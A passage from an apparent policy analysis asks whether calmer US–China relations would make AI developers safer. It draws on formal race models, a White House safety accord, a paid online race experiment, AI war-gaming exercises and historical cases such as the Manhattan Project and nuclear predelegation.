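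As an alternative to MAIM, Wildeford and Delaney suggest that the United States could harden its data centres, conceal how far its systems had advanced and threaten massive retaliation. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed red lines. Hardening would take time and money, so it might also slow a developer down. But secrecy would keep out independent evaluators as well as spies, and it would make an agreement with rivals harder to verify.

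MAIM also conflicts with ordinary security. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid drastically hardening their AI facilities, which could look like preparation for a bid for dominance. Brundage thinks the United States and China might each benefit if the other's AI projects were well protected, because theft could put dangerous models in the hands of terrorists or smaller states. A data centre that is easy for a rival government to sabotage may also be easier for criminals to break into.

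A developer that believes it is close to success may hurry under the threat of sabotage, because time spent on safety testing lowers its chance of finishing. For example, if sabotage has a 5% chance of ending the project each month, a developer that needs 12 months has a 54% chance of finishing. Another six months of safety testing would reduce that to 40%.

The threat of sabotage would encourage testing if rivals attacked only careless projects. But a government that fears domination also has reason to attack careful projects, perhaps even more reason, because a well-tested system is more likely to work. Rivals that mainly feared losing control of AI would be more willing to leave a careful project alone. MAIM is therefore most likely to encourage safety between governments that don't much mind each other's success, which need it least.

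Private companies have weak security, so they might not be able to hide or rush their projects for long without help. A company that expected an attack by a foreign state would probably ask its own government for protection, and the government might want control of the project in return.

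## Does the pressure come from other countries or from other companies?

American AI companies would still compete with each other for the same customers, no matter how calm relations between governments became. If that competition causes most of the hurry, better relations with China would do little to make the companies more careful.

Company leaders often say they would slow down if their competitors did. In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Fudenberg and Koh quote his answer, "I think so." Amodei agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. The question covered every competitor, so the answers don't show whether American or Chinese ones worried them more.

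### A race among three companies

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a race with no foreign rivals. Three companies compete during what Gan calls the takeoff period, which starts when AI can automate the engineering work of building AI and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field.

Each company divides its computing power among customers, safety research and research that makes its models more capable. Safety always gets 5%. Each company chooses a share x for capability research, keeps to it throughout, and gives the rest to customers. If x is 50%, the period lasts 18 months. For other shares, its length T in months follows from

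2^(T/12) = 1 + 1.83 × √(0.5/x).

Halving the research share to 25% lengthens the period by only about four months. Computing power doubles every six months whatever the companies do, so a slower company has more computing power when it reaches each stage.

The danger at any moment has two sources. Having a powerful model in use is risky every month (h in the formula below), and training a stronger one adds risk with each step forward (k). Safety knowledge, S, reduces both:

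danger per month = (h + k × speed of progress) × e^(−S).

A year of safety research at the 5% share cuts all later danger by about 64%. The chance of a catastrophe during the period is 1 − e^(−H), where H is the sum of the monthly dangers. That chance is 75% when all three companies use half their computing power for capability research. Three quarters of the total danger falls in the last three months, when the models are strongest and progress is fastest.

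Slowing down gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each stage, but it also means living with each dangerous model for longer. With Gan's numbers, the first effect is larger, so delay makes the companies safer.

The companies hurry anyway, partly because leading the market brings a commercial prize. Finishing earlier improves a company's chance of winning the prize but doesn't guarantee a win, since customers can switch later. A company one year ahead of two level rivals wins 55% of the time, compared with a third of the time if all three are level. A catastrophe caused by any of them destroys the prize and all three businesses.

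### Why the companies go so fast

Gan calculates how much total danger would have to fall for a company to accept another month of delay. A company with no rivals would require a 0.25% reduction to make up for receiving its profits a month later. Competing for the prize raises the required reduction by 2.5 percentage points, because a month's delay also lowers the company's chance of winning.

The company also ignores the harm that its speed could do to the other two companies, which is called the hazard externality. Each of the three companies counts only a third of the danger it adds, so the total cut in danger has to be three times as large before delay seems worthwhile. That raises the required cut to 3 × 2.75%, or about 8.3%.

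Gan compares this race with a rule that sets the same research share for all three companies, at the level that is best for them together. The table also shows the results of removing only the contest or only the externality. The 37-month figure comes from putting Gan's research share into the formula above.

| Conditions | Cut in danger demanded for a month's delay | Share for capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
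|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| No hazard externality | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| No contest for the prize | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The contest's share of the gap between 75% and 6% depends on which cause is removed first. Removing the contest first lowers the risk from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the gap. If the externality is removed first, the risk falls to 33%, and removing the contest then lowers it to 6%, which is 39% of the gap. The contest's average share over the two orders is 65%.

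The contest's share of the damage depends on which cause is removed first, because the two causes multiply each other. Ignoring two thirds of the danger triples the effect of every reason to hurry, including the prize, so removing either cause makes the other much less damaging.

### What the numbers rest on

Gan's inputs are judgments about a scenario, not estimates of what real companies will do or how dangerous AI is. The 18 months, the 75% and the number of companies come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead, the contest accounts for 69% of the gap when it is counted first and 20% when it is counted second. The average is 44%, so the externality matters slightly more than the contest.

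Gan didn't measure the strength of the contest either. The model assumes that racing companies spend half their computing power on capability research, and then sets the contest strong enough to explain whatever part of that spending discounting and the externality can't. If the companies were hurrying because their government wanted to beat China, this method would count that pressure as part of the contest.

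The model shows that companies in one country could race dangerously without a foreign rival, but not whether commercial rivalry is the main reason they hurry now.

Gan finds that if the prize makes up a quarter of what the companies have at stake instead of half, they put about 8% of their computing power into capability research and the risk falls to 49%. Calmer relations could have a similar effect by shrinking the prize if much of it came from military contracts or government support for a national champion, but they would hardly change a prize that came from ordinary customers.

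The common rule in the table is also extreme, since capability research almost stops at 0.06%. The model leaves out customer revenue, which might make companies want better AI sooner. A real rule would probably allow much faster progress.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary safety agreement. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia. The heads of Microsoft and the chip company AMD attended the meeting but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

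Each company is to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training and in use. An internal team will check that these controls work, an outside auditor will check them again, and an independent board committee will oversee the results. The companies will also meet regularly to agree on standards.

The accord sets no penalties. As NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) points out, it doesn't say who will choose the outside auditors or what standards they will apply. The accord does allow that the measures might later become law. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and Amodei called it only "a start".

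It also puts no limit on how fast the companies develop AI, so Gan concludes that it won't slow the race. Each company can still choose its own research share and still gains as much from finishing early. Making the audits compulsory by law wouldn't change that incentive.

The audits could still reduce the danger if they led companies to do more safety work. In Gan's model, if every company raised its safety share from 5% to 25%, the racing companies would also go faster, putting the remaining 75% into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, the chance would be 4%. The extra speed cancels only part of the safety gain, an example of risk compensation across a whole industry.

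Companies couldn't easily fix this by promising to slow down. If one company cut its research share to 0.06%, its rivals would reduce theirs only from 50% to 35%. The risk would fall to 57%. A rule that bound everyone would reduce the risk by about four times as much.

Gan's model leaves out some ways the accord could matter. An auditor might discover an incident that frightens the public into demanding a law, or companies might use the regular meetings to discuss pace. Competition law could hinder those discussions, because an agreement among rivals to hold back a product resembles a cartel.

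### More companies, promises and a public project

In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe rises from 53% with two companies to 81% with four. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that more companies make the race riskier.

The three economists add that above a certain number of companies, firms keep racing even when they expect advanced AI to do them more harm than good. Wioletta Dziuda, one of the three, explains in a summary by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where she works, that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well try to win. This would explain why some company leaders warn about AI while spending billions on it. It would also give them an honest reason to ask for regulation, since a rule that applied to every company would let each one slow down without falling behind.

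Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful than Gan about promises to move cautiously. In their model, if a company can convince its rivals that it will keep such a promise, they should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. In Gan's model, when one company slows a little, its rivals also slow if the prize is large compared with the rest of their business, but speed up if it is small. With the baseline numbers, they respond only when the company slows a great deal. In both models the promise has to be credible, which is difficult for a company that does much of its most advanced work in private.

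Governments could also enter the race. Harris School of Public Policy reports that in the model, a public project designed to put safety first can improve the outcome by encouraging private competitors to be more careful. But a government that feared a foreign rival might design its project for speed, which would add another competitor with a very large budget. International calm would matter a good deal here because it would affect what the government wanted from the project.

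Giving each company more resources can make them safer when there are only a few, because they can work on safety as well as speed, but extra resources make the race more dangerous when there are many. A government that restricted computing power without reducing the number of companies could therefore do harm in some cases.

### When companies can restrain each other

In Gan's model, companies choose their research share once, so they can't punish a rival that breaks a promise. Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* lets two companies change speed at any time. Safety research progresses steadily at a fraction g of the companies' top speed, and danger arises only while the more advanced company is ahead of it. A year of full-speed progress raises a company's profits at a rate α and lowers its rival's at a rate β.

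Suppose, with invented numbers, that g is a half, α is 20% and β is 10%, and that the yearly risk of disaster is the same however far the companies get ahead of safety research. If both race instead of keeping pace with safety research, each makes an extra half-year of progress every year. This adds (1 − g)(α − β), or 5% a year, to the growth of their profits. If the risk of disaster is below 5% a year, racing pays better for both of them, and they won't sustain a mutual slowdown.

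A company that slows down alone loses more, (1 − g)α or 10% a year, because its rival keeps moving. When the risk is between 5% and 10%, both companies would be better off if they kept pace with safety research, but each will race if it expects the other to. They can both hold back if each threatens to race as soon as the other does. When the risk is above 10%, racing forever is no longer worthwhile, because a leader would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did.

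A common rule is most useful in the middle range, where the companies want the same thing and need only assurance that the others will do it too. American company leaders talk as if they were in that range. After Amodei's September 2026 essay, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Hassabis and Elon Musk voiced support for slowing down, and 1,386 employees of leading AI companies had signed a statement in July calling for an international effort to develop the tools for it. The leaders' support is weak evidence, though, because they could voice it without slowing down.

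The companies in this model care only about their own profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier if companies also cared about harm to everyone else, and they think the results might apply to the United States and China too. If so, competition at home and abroad are the same kind of problem, except that no government has authority over both countries to impose a rule, as one could on companies within its borders.

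### Why a government might refuse to impose a rule

Other American leaders besides Trump have given China as a reason not to slow AI companies down. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, quotes Vice President JD Vance's worry that if the United States paused for safety, Americans could end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." It also quotes Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, who said of military AI that "speed wins" and that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment". Hegseth was stating, as government policy, a trade-off very close to the one in the first race model.

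The argument has support in both parties. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes a Senate hearing in May 2025 at which Republican Ted Cruz said America had to beat China in the AI race, and Democrat Maria Cantwell said she wanted to win against China too. Altman, who testified, asked for sensible regulation "that does not slow us down". The article concludes that fear of falling behind has become a powerful political argument against regulating AI.

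American companies may be hurrying because of each other, but the government could stop that with a common rule. If these politicians mean what they say, fear of China gives it a reason not to. Calm between the two countries could then make developers safer, even with the same commercial incentives, by making the government more willing to regulate them.

However, fear of China doesn't always prevent regulation. President Biden also insisted that America, rather than China, must lead the world in AI, and *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes an account that private conversations with his senior officials always came back to China. His administration still ordered companies to report basic safety information. According to *The AI Race Isn't Real*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, Trump cancelled that order soon after taking office, and the idea of a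 race against China is central to his move towards deregulation.

The two presidents faced much the same rival and made different choices, so their beliefs about the danger of AI must matter too. A president who thinks AI is safe will see little reason for a common rule even if China is friendly. But Biden's order is weak evidence that a frightened government would impose a real limit on speed, because reporting takes a company very little time, and someone worried about losing a race would object to being slowed down.

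### Who talks about the race

Companies gain when governments believe in a race they must not lose. Rendall and colleagues use Ó hÉigeartaigh's work on the origins of this story. He calls the idea of a race towards a decisive strategic advantage a dangerous fiction, and worries that it could become true because people believe it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* draws on a paper he wrote with three co-authors about how technology companies promoted the idea. The article reports that the largest companies have invoked the race with China in newspaper advertisements, policy papers and congressional hearings. It also quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who argued in an essay against AI safety regulation that the greatest risk of AI is Chinese dominance.

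*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes a longer statement of the case, which adds that many of the people promoting the story stand to profit from it through investments and looser rules. On this account, the actual race to advanced AI is mostly between companies headquartered in the United States.

The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, says industry has used the idea of an arms race with China to argue against regulation since the mid-2010s, well before recent AI models. It was one of the main arguments against a federal data protection law and a set of antitrust reforms. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, found that industry representatives often cited competition and hostility between countries.

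Companies have used the China argument against privacy and antitrust laws, which have little to do with who develops advanced AI first. This suggests that they cite China whenever they want to avoid a rule. If relations improved, they would still want to avoid rules, and could argue instead that regulation destroys jobs or protects large companies from small ones.

The companies' argument about foreign competition can be true even though it suits them. Chinese developers are competing, and officials have their own reasons to worry about a rival with a large army. Companies also wouldn't keep using the argument unless it worked on people who were already afraid. Calmer relations would make it less persuasive, even if the companies became no keener on regulation.

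### How the two races interact

A rough calculation with Gan's results shows why it may be a mistake to ask which race matters more. Suppose three American companies and one Chinese company compete on equal terms. The risk of catastrophe is then 81%. If the Chinese company dropped out but the Americans kept racing each other, the risk would be 75%. If the Chinese company stayed in and an American rule made the three American companies behave like one, leaving two competitors, the risk would be 53%. A rule that covered all four companies would reduce it to 6%.

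On these numbers, removing the foreign rival does very little by itself, which supports the objection that calm would change little. But most of the possible improvement comes from a rule that covers both countries, and hostile governments are unlikely to agree to one. The comparison is crude because it gives every competitor the same resources and stakes, and because China has several developers that also race each other.

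The foreign rival also affects how strict a domestic rule can be. Gan works out the best rule when companies may finish at most 12 months later than they would in a race. The six-month row below comes from the same equations with a six-month limit.

| Longest delay the government allows | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 months | 75% |
| 6 months | 24 months | 62% |
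| 12 months | 30 months | 47% |
| No limit | 69 months | 6% |

If Chinese developers are six or seven months behind, as ChinaTalk estimated, a government determined to stay ahead might think it could allow a delay of only about six months, which would bring less than a fifth of the possible reduction in risk. A government less afraid of coming second could allow a longer delay, as could one that believed ChinaTalk's argument that Chinese developers would also slow down if they had fewer new American models to learn from.

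Hostility between countries can rule out some solutions. In Gan's model, companies slow to the pace of the common rule if each publishes its capability research immediately, because nobody can get ahead and every company bears the full danger of its own work. But publication would also give foreign rivals the research, an effect Gan leaves out, so a government on bad terms with China would probably forbid publication.

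Competition between companies also affects rivalry between countries. The United States can't credibly offer China a slowdown if it has no power over its own companies, and a purely voluntary accord doesn't give it that power. Chinese officials who see American companies racing each other may conclude that America is racing China, even if American diplomats say otherwise. A domestic rule with inspections would give the two governments something to exchange.

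Diplomacy can also delay regulation simply by taking up officials' time. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reported in May that preparations for a federal response to the next generation of AI were running late. Officials disagreed with each other, and Trump's trip to China for a summit left them short of time.

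## How do people behave when they play out an AI race?

The race models assume that each competitor works out how much speed is worth and acts accordingly. Real people might instead copy a rival, panic when they fall behind, or stay careful out of habit. To find out, researchers have paid volunteers to race each other and asked policymakers and technologists to act out AI crises.

### The rules of the experiment

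Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han published *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* in July 2026. Pairs of strangers played online as two companies competing for "technological supremacy". In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Choosing Safe moved a player forward one step, and choosing Unsafe moved them one and a half. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average.

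Whoever had taken more steps won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players got 50 each. Players also earned a small amount each round. If both chose Safe, they got 1 point each, and if both chose Unsafe, they got 2 each. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player got 2.4 and the Safe player got 0.6. Choosing Unsafe therefore earned a player more in every round, whatever the other player did.

A winner who had chosen Unsafe risked a setback, which wiped out their earnings from the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a cap of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With the 60% cap, a winner who had chosen Unsafe half the time had a 30% chance of a setback. Losers couldn't suffer a setback, and one player's setback didn't hurt the other.

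This table uses Fernández Domingos and Han's formulas to show average earnings, in points, for players who make the same choice in every round.

| Cap on the risk | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | Unsafe against a Safe rival | Safe against an Unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 |

With the 10% cap, Unsafe is the better choice for both players. With the higher caps, the payoffs in the table form a trust dilemma, in which Unsafe is the better choice only against a rival who also plays Unsafe.

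But players can also switch between rounds, which makes mutual safety fragile. Against a rival who always plays Safe, a single Unsafe choice puts a player half a step ahead, which is enough to win the whole prize, so the game is extremely decisive. In a nine-round race with the 90% cap, that one choice carries only a 10% risk of a setback. The theory suggests that people will cut corners in such a race even if they have little against each other.

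### What the participants did

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and 340 finished the experiment. Their average age was about 28, and 44% were from South Africa.

From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe an average of 64% of the time with the 10% cap and 56% with each of the higher caps.

The data supported neither of the two predictions that Fernández Domingos and Han registered before collecting it. They had expected people to play more safely with a 90% cap than with a 60% cap. They had also expected people's attitude to risk, measured by which of six gambles they picked beforehand, to affect how often they chose Unsafe.

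People did choose Unsafe more often with the 10% cap, but this is weak evidence that they responded to the danger. Fernández Domingos and Han added that group later, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% in the group with the 60% cap. The difference between the groups is not statistically significant in regressions that control for nationality, age and sex.

They then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. This search was exploratory, so it was more likely to turn up patterns that are due to chance.

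The clearest pattern was that people tended to choose Unsafe after their opponent had done so. Among players whose own last choice was Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were nearly twice as high after an Unsafe move by the opponent (a regression coefficient of about 0.6). For example, a player who would otherwise have had a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe had a chance of about 65% after such a move.

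The type of regression that Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered gives a coefficient of only 0.28, which would raise a 50% chance to 57% and narrowly misses statistical significance. This regression allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout the race, so part of the larger estimate may reflect lasting differences between pairs rather than responses to the previous move.

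The evidence about falling behind is weaker still, despite the paper's title. When both players had just chosen Safe, a player one step further ahead had about a 43% chance of choosing Unsafe instead of 50%. This result is statistically significant only when the regression includes each player's first-round choice. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those further ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often. In a simpler regression that averages over these situations, leaders chose Unsafe slightly more often than laggards, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

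The design also makes it hard to study how being ahead or behind affects players' choices, because players could fall behind only by choosing Safe more often than their opponent. The players who led and those who trailed may therefore have been different kinds of people from the start. The experiment offers little support for the theory that whoever is behind in a hostile race will gamble.

To explain the copying, Fernández Domingos and Han built a model in which strategies that earn more become more common. Each player either chooses Safe every round, chooses Unsafe every round, or starts with one of the two and then copies the opponent's last move. If earnings strongly affect which strategies spread, the model predicts almost no Unsafe play with the 90% cap, but the participants chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The model fits the data best when earnings hardly matter and players often switch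 strategies at random, so it isn't strong evidence that earnings explain the copying.

With the game's 90% cap, a player's best reply to an Unsafe rival is to stay half a step behind, because only winners suffer setbacks. In a real AI race, losing wouldn't protect a developer from a disaster.

### What the experiment can and can't say about calm

The experiment doesn't test whether calm makes developers safer. Every participant had one rival and the same prize, and only the cap on the risk changed. The instructions mentioned neither countries nor AI and gave the players no reason to like or fear each other. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that they held the competition fixed and made the risk private, whereas many real safety failures harm other people too.

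Still, the participants often chose Unsafe against strangers they had no quarrel with, and the size of the prize could explain this. A player who expected to lose and finish with 18 points would gain on average by accepting any risk up to about 85% to finish with 118 instead. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, only a team with an enmity of 0.85 would take such a risk. This fits the objection that a commercial prize can make developers hurry even when nobody is hostile.

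Copying could add to the benefits of calm if developers on good terms started carefully and then matched each other's caution. But the experiment doesn't show that friendlier players start more carefully, and people who chose Unsafe in the first round were only slightly more likely to choose it later.

### Intelligence Rising

Role-playing games give players far more choices, including diplomacy, but provide much weaker evidence about causes. The best-documented one about an AI race is Intelligence Rising. Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox (2020) described an early version in *Exploring AI Futures Through Role-Play*, after trying it at more than 30 events with between 3 and 70 participants.

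A game usually has four teams, which play governments such as those of the United States and China and companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that a game takes four or five hours, and that the designers find in-person games more instructive than online ones.

In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) draw lessons from 43 games held between 2020 and 2024. They report that no team delayed deploying a system because of safety concerns. The game's score for world stability typically fell from 7 out of 10 at the start to 2 or 3. They conclude that AI races are destabilising and that international cooperation is crucial for avoiding catastrophe.

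The games are only weak evidence against the claim that calm makes developers safer. The teams didn't wait even though the games started in a fairly stable world, but the most dangerous systems presumably came later, after stability had fallen. We can't tell from the games what the teams would have done with those systems if the stability score had stayed at 7.

The evidence is also weak because it rests on the recollections of three people who designed and ran the games, and they had written records for only 17 of the 43 games. They also wrote the rules, so the fall in stability partly reflects their own view of what races do. Players lose nothing real if the imaginary world ends, and they may not want to spend an afternoon's game waiting for safety tests.

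### RAND's crisis exercises

In RAND's exercises, players act as advisers to the American president. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. The players first learn from American intelligence that China has decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to build human-level AI within 12 months. Then a leading American company says it has already reached that level and asks the government for direct support.

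Players who were more worried about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American AI or hold back China's. Those who stressed the safety risks were willing to give up some of America's advantage to reach an understanding with Beijing. Players who thought the first country to succeed would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures.

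This fits the idea that fear of a rival leads people to choose speed. It also suggests that beliefs about AI matter a great deal, because the players disagreed despite having the same information about China. But the players Predd and colleagues observed may have already held these opinions before the game. Someone who already wanted to confront China might have played down the dangers of AI to justify it.

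Girven reported in October 2025 that RAND had run 52 two-hour sessions of such exercises, covering nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player-hours, which works out at about 13 players per session. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the number of simulations in the hundreds.

### Experiments that come closer

There appears to be no published experiment that varies hostility, group identity or trust between competitors in an AI race and then measures how careful they are. The closest studies measure opinions instead.

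*AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, reports a survey experiment. Some respondents read that an AI arms race between the United States and China could increase the risk of a catastrophic war. Another group read the same warning with a quotation from Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of all people. Respondents then said whether the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind, and whether it should work hard to cooperate with China even if that meant losing some of its advantages. They had nothing at stake in their answers, so the survey can't show whether they would give up a prize of their own to be safer.

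A much smaller experiment, reported on LessWrong in *conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, asked 42 people how likely the United States and China were to cooperate in four ways. About half, chosen at random, first imagined being an American president who had just learned of a Chinese AI breakthrough. Imagining this crisis may have made people expect more cooperation, which would be some evidence against the claim that calm helps. But the sample was small, and participants were predicting what governments would do, not deciding how careful to be themselves.

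### How to test the claim directly

Researchers could adapt Fernández Domingos and Han's game. The most important change would be to share the danger, so that a winner's setback wiped out both players' money. Each player could start with 100 points, and the loser of the race would give up 80 of them in the hostile version and only 10 in the calm version. Researchers could also vary the winner's prize to see whether calm still helps when the commercial gain is large.

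For simplicity, this example assumes that the rounds themselves pay nothing. The table shows how much enmity, as measured in the race models, these invented amounts would produce.

| What the loser gives up | Prize of 20 points | Prize of 100 points |
|---|---|---|
| 80 points | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| 10 points | 0.25 | 0.55 |

If the models are right, calm should make players much more careful when the prize is small and have a weaker effect when it is large. If calm made no difference with either prize, that would be evidence against the claim, at least for people playing games.

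Calm between countries also involves trust, which amounts of money don't capture. Another version could keep the stakes the same for everyone but have some pairs first play a game in which they could help each other, and other pairs a game in which they could rob each other. If the pairs who could help each other then raced more carefully, trust would matter in its own right.

Two more changes would make the game match the claim more closely. Researchers could assign head starts at random, so that falling behind no longer depended on a player's own caution. They could also let players choose when to deploy and spend each round before that on testing, building a stronger system or paid work elsewhere. That would show whether players who felt less pressure used the time for safety or for something else.

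Such an experiment would cost at most about £5,000 at the original rates of pay, with 90 pairs in each of the table's four combinations, or 720 people in total. In Fernández Domingos and Han's data, the standard deviation of people's shares of Unsafe choices was about 24 percentage points. With that much variation, 90 pairs in each version would give about an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference between two versions, even if both members of a pair always behaved alike. Detecting a five-point difference with the same probability would take about 360 pairs in each.

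Volunteers playing for a few pounds may not behave like the head of an AI company, so the test is worth repeating with experts. RAND could give every group the same crisis and the same intelligence about China's programme, but tell half that relations with China were friendly and half that they were hostile. Each group would then decide whether to delay deployment by six months for testing. If half of the groups told that relations were hostile chose to delay, 50 runs would reliably detect an effect only if about 86% of the groups told that relations were friendly did so. With 200 runs, about 69% would be enough.

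## What happened in earlier races for dangerous technologies?

Earlier races had higher stakes than any experiment, and the people in them left some record of which precautions they took or dropped. But nobody could vary the hostility between rivals while keeping everything else the same. The nearest substitute is a case where a rivalry eased or ended while the work went on. This happened with the atomic bomb project, the control of American nuclear weapons and the Soviet biological weapons programme. It didn't happen in the race for Covid-19 vaccines, but that race shows how some developers behaved while their rivals cut corners.

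### The bomb and the atmosphere

In the summer of 1942, physicists met in Berkeley, California, to work out how to build an atomic bomb. *Safety Not Guaranteed* recounts that Edward Teller realised the explosion might set off fusion in the nitrogen of the air or the hydrogen of the oceans and destroy all complex life. He took the problem to other physicists, including Hans Bethe, an authority on fusion, who soon found mistakes in Teller's calculation. A journalist later interviewed Bethe for Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*.

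Arthur Compton, one of the Manhattan Project's leaders, remembered being horrified. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes his view that it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind. The novelist Pearl Buck reported in 1959 that Compton would have stopped the project if the risk had been above about three in a million.

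In Armstrong and colleagues' model, that limit would correspond to an enmity of almost zero. Compton dreaded a German victory, but he thought the end of all life was incomparably worse. Developers who believe that a disaster would be total may therefore be careful even in a war against a hated enemy. But Buck wrote 14 years after the war, so the exact figure may not be reliable.

A 1946 report by three of the project's scientists explains why a nuclear bomb would not ignite the air. Fusion can spread only if each newly heated region of air produces more energy than it loses. The scientists deliberately exaggerated the danger, for example by assuming that nitrogen nuclei would react very easily, but still found that losses exceeded gains at every temperature. The margin was smallest at temperatures that only a bomb of more than 1,000 cubic metres could produce. The report still called for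 more work because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

The first test took place on 16 July 1945. The report came out a year later, though the scientists had done similar calculations before the test. The flash lasted longer than James Conant, a senior administrator, had expected, and for a moment he thought the atmosphere had caught fire.

The physicists seem to have taken the worst danger seriously enough, but the project was less careful about fallout. It delayed the test by an hour and a half because of rain but didn't warn or evacuate people living nearby, partly to keep the bomb secret.

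### Why the work went on after Germany's defeat

Fear of a German bomb got the American project started and persuaded many refugee scientists to join it. The project didn't slow down when captured papers showed in late 1944 that Germany was nowhere near having a bomb, or when Germany surrendered in May 1945. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had joined because of the German threat, left once he learned that Germany wasn't close to a bomb, but almost all his colleagues stayed.

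There were other reasons to continue the Manhattan Project after Germany surrendered. The United States was still fighting Japan, and the project had cost nearly $2 billion. President Truman also wanted to know whether the bomb worked before he met Stalin at Potsdam, and the test took place the day before the conference opened. Robert Wilson, who led a research division at the Los Alamos laboratory, said decades later that he wished he had stopped to reconsider when Germany fell, but that people around him weren't thinking that way at the time.

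The Manhattan Project continued after Germany surrendered. This is only weak evidence against the claim that calm makes developers safer, because the world wasn't calm in the summer of 1945. But it does show that a project can continue after the fear that started it has gone. By the time of the surrender, the project had a budget, a schedule and thousands of staff, and its leaders had found new uses for the bomb.

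### Who could use American nuclear weapons

By the late 1950s, a Soviet attack might have cut commanders off from the president before he could give any orders. Eisenhower therefore authorised senior commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons in an emergency. *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) published the orders. They applied to attacks on the United States or on major American forces abroad, and only until the commander could reach the president. For forces abroad, they didn't clearly distinguish nuclear attacks from conventional ones, so if Soviet tanks had overrun American troops in West Germany, the commander in Europe could have used nuclear weapons first.

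Eisenhower knowingly accepted a higher risk of accidental war in return for a faster response. Stafford and colleagues quote his worry about "something foolish down the chain of command". Burr describes him tightening the wording over several drafts and objecting that giving a local commander the authority to use nuclear weapons would be "getting pretty far out". But the commander in the Pacific, who lost contact with Washington for part of every day, passed the authority on to his own subordinates.

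Eisenhower wanted only six or seven commanders to read the instructions. His secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, feared that allies who found out would try to restrict the weapons or even expel American forces. Because the policy was secret, the people who would have suffered from a mistake couldn't object to it. Stafford and colleagues point out that a secret policy also couldn't deter a Soviet attack.

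Fear of the Soviet Union was clearly the reason for predelegating authority to use nuclear weapons, but better relations didn't end the policy. *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (National Security Archive, 1998) reports that Eisenhower approved the instructions in late 1959, only weeks after the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, paid a friendly visit to the United States. *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show* (Los Angeles Times) reports that Kennedy and Johnson seem to have kept them, although relations improved after 1962. The National Security Archive says the presidents issued such instructions partly to reduce the danger of an all-out nuclear exchange, so they may not have seen the policy as careless.

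### The slow arrival of the locks

Around 1960, members of Congress visiting bases in Europe found an allied aircraft loaded with American nuclear weapons and ready for take-off, with a foreign pilot in the cockpit. One young American with a carbine was guarding it. He said he would shoot the pilot if the pilot tried to leave without permission, and Harold Agnew, a physicist on the visit, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

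The proposed remedy was a coded lock called the permissive action link. The heads of the armed forces objected that no single device could improve both safety and readiness, and they thought readiness mattered more.

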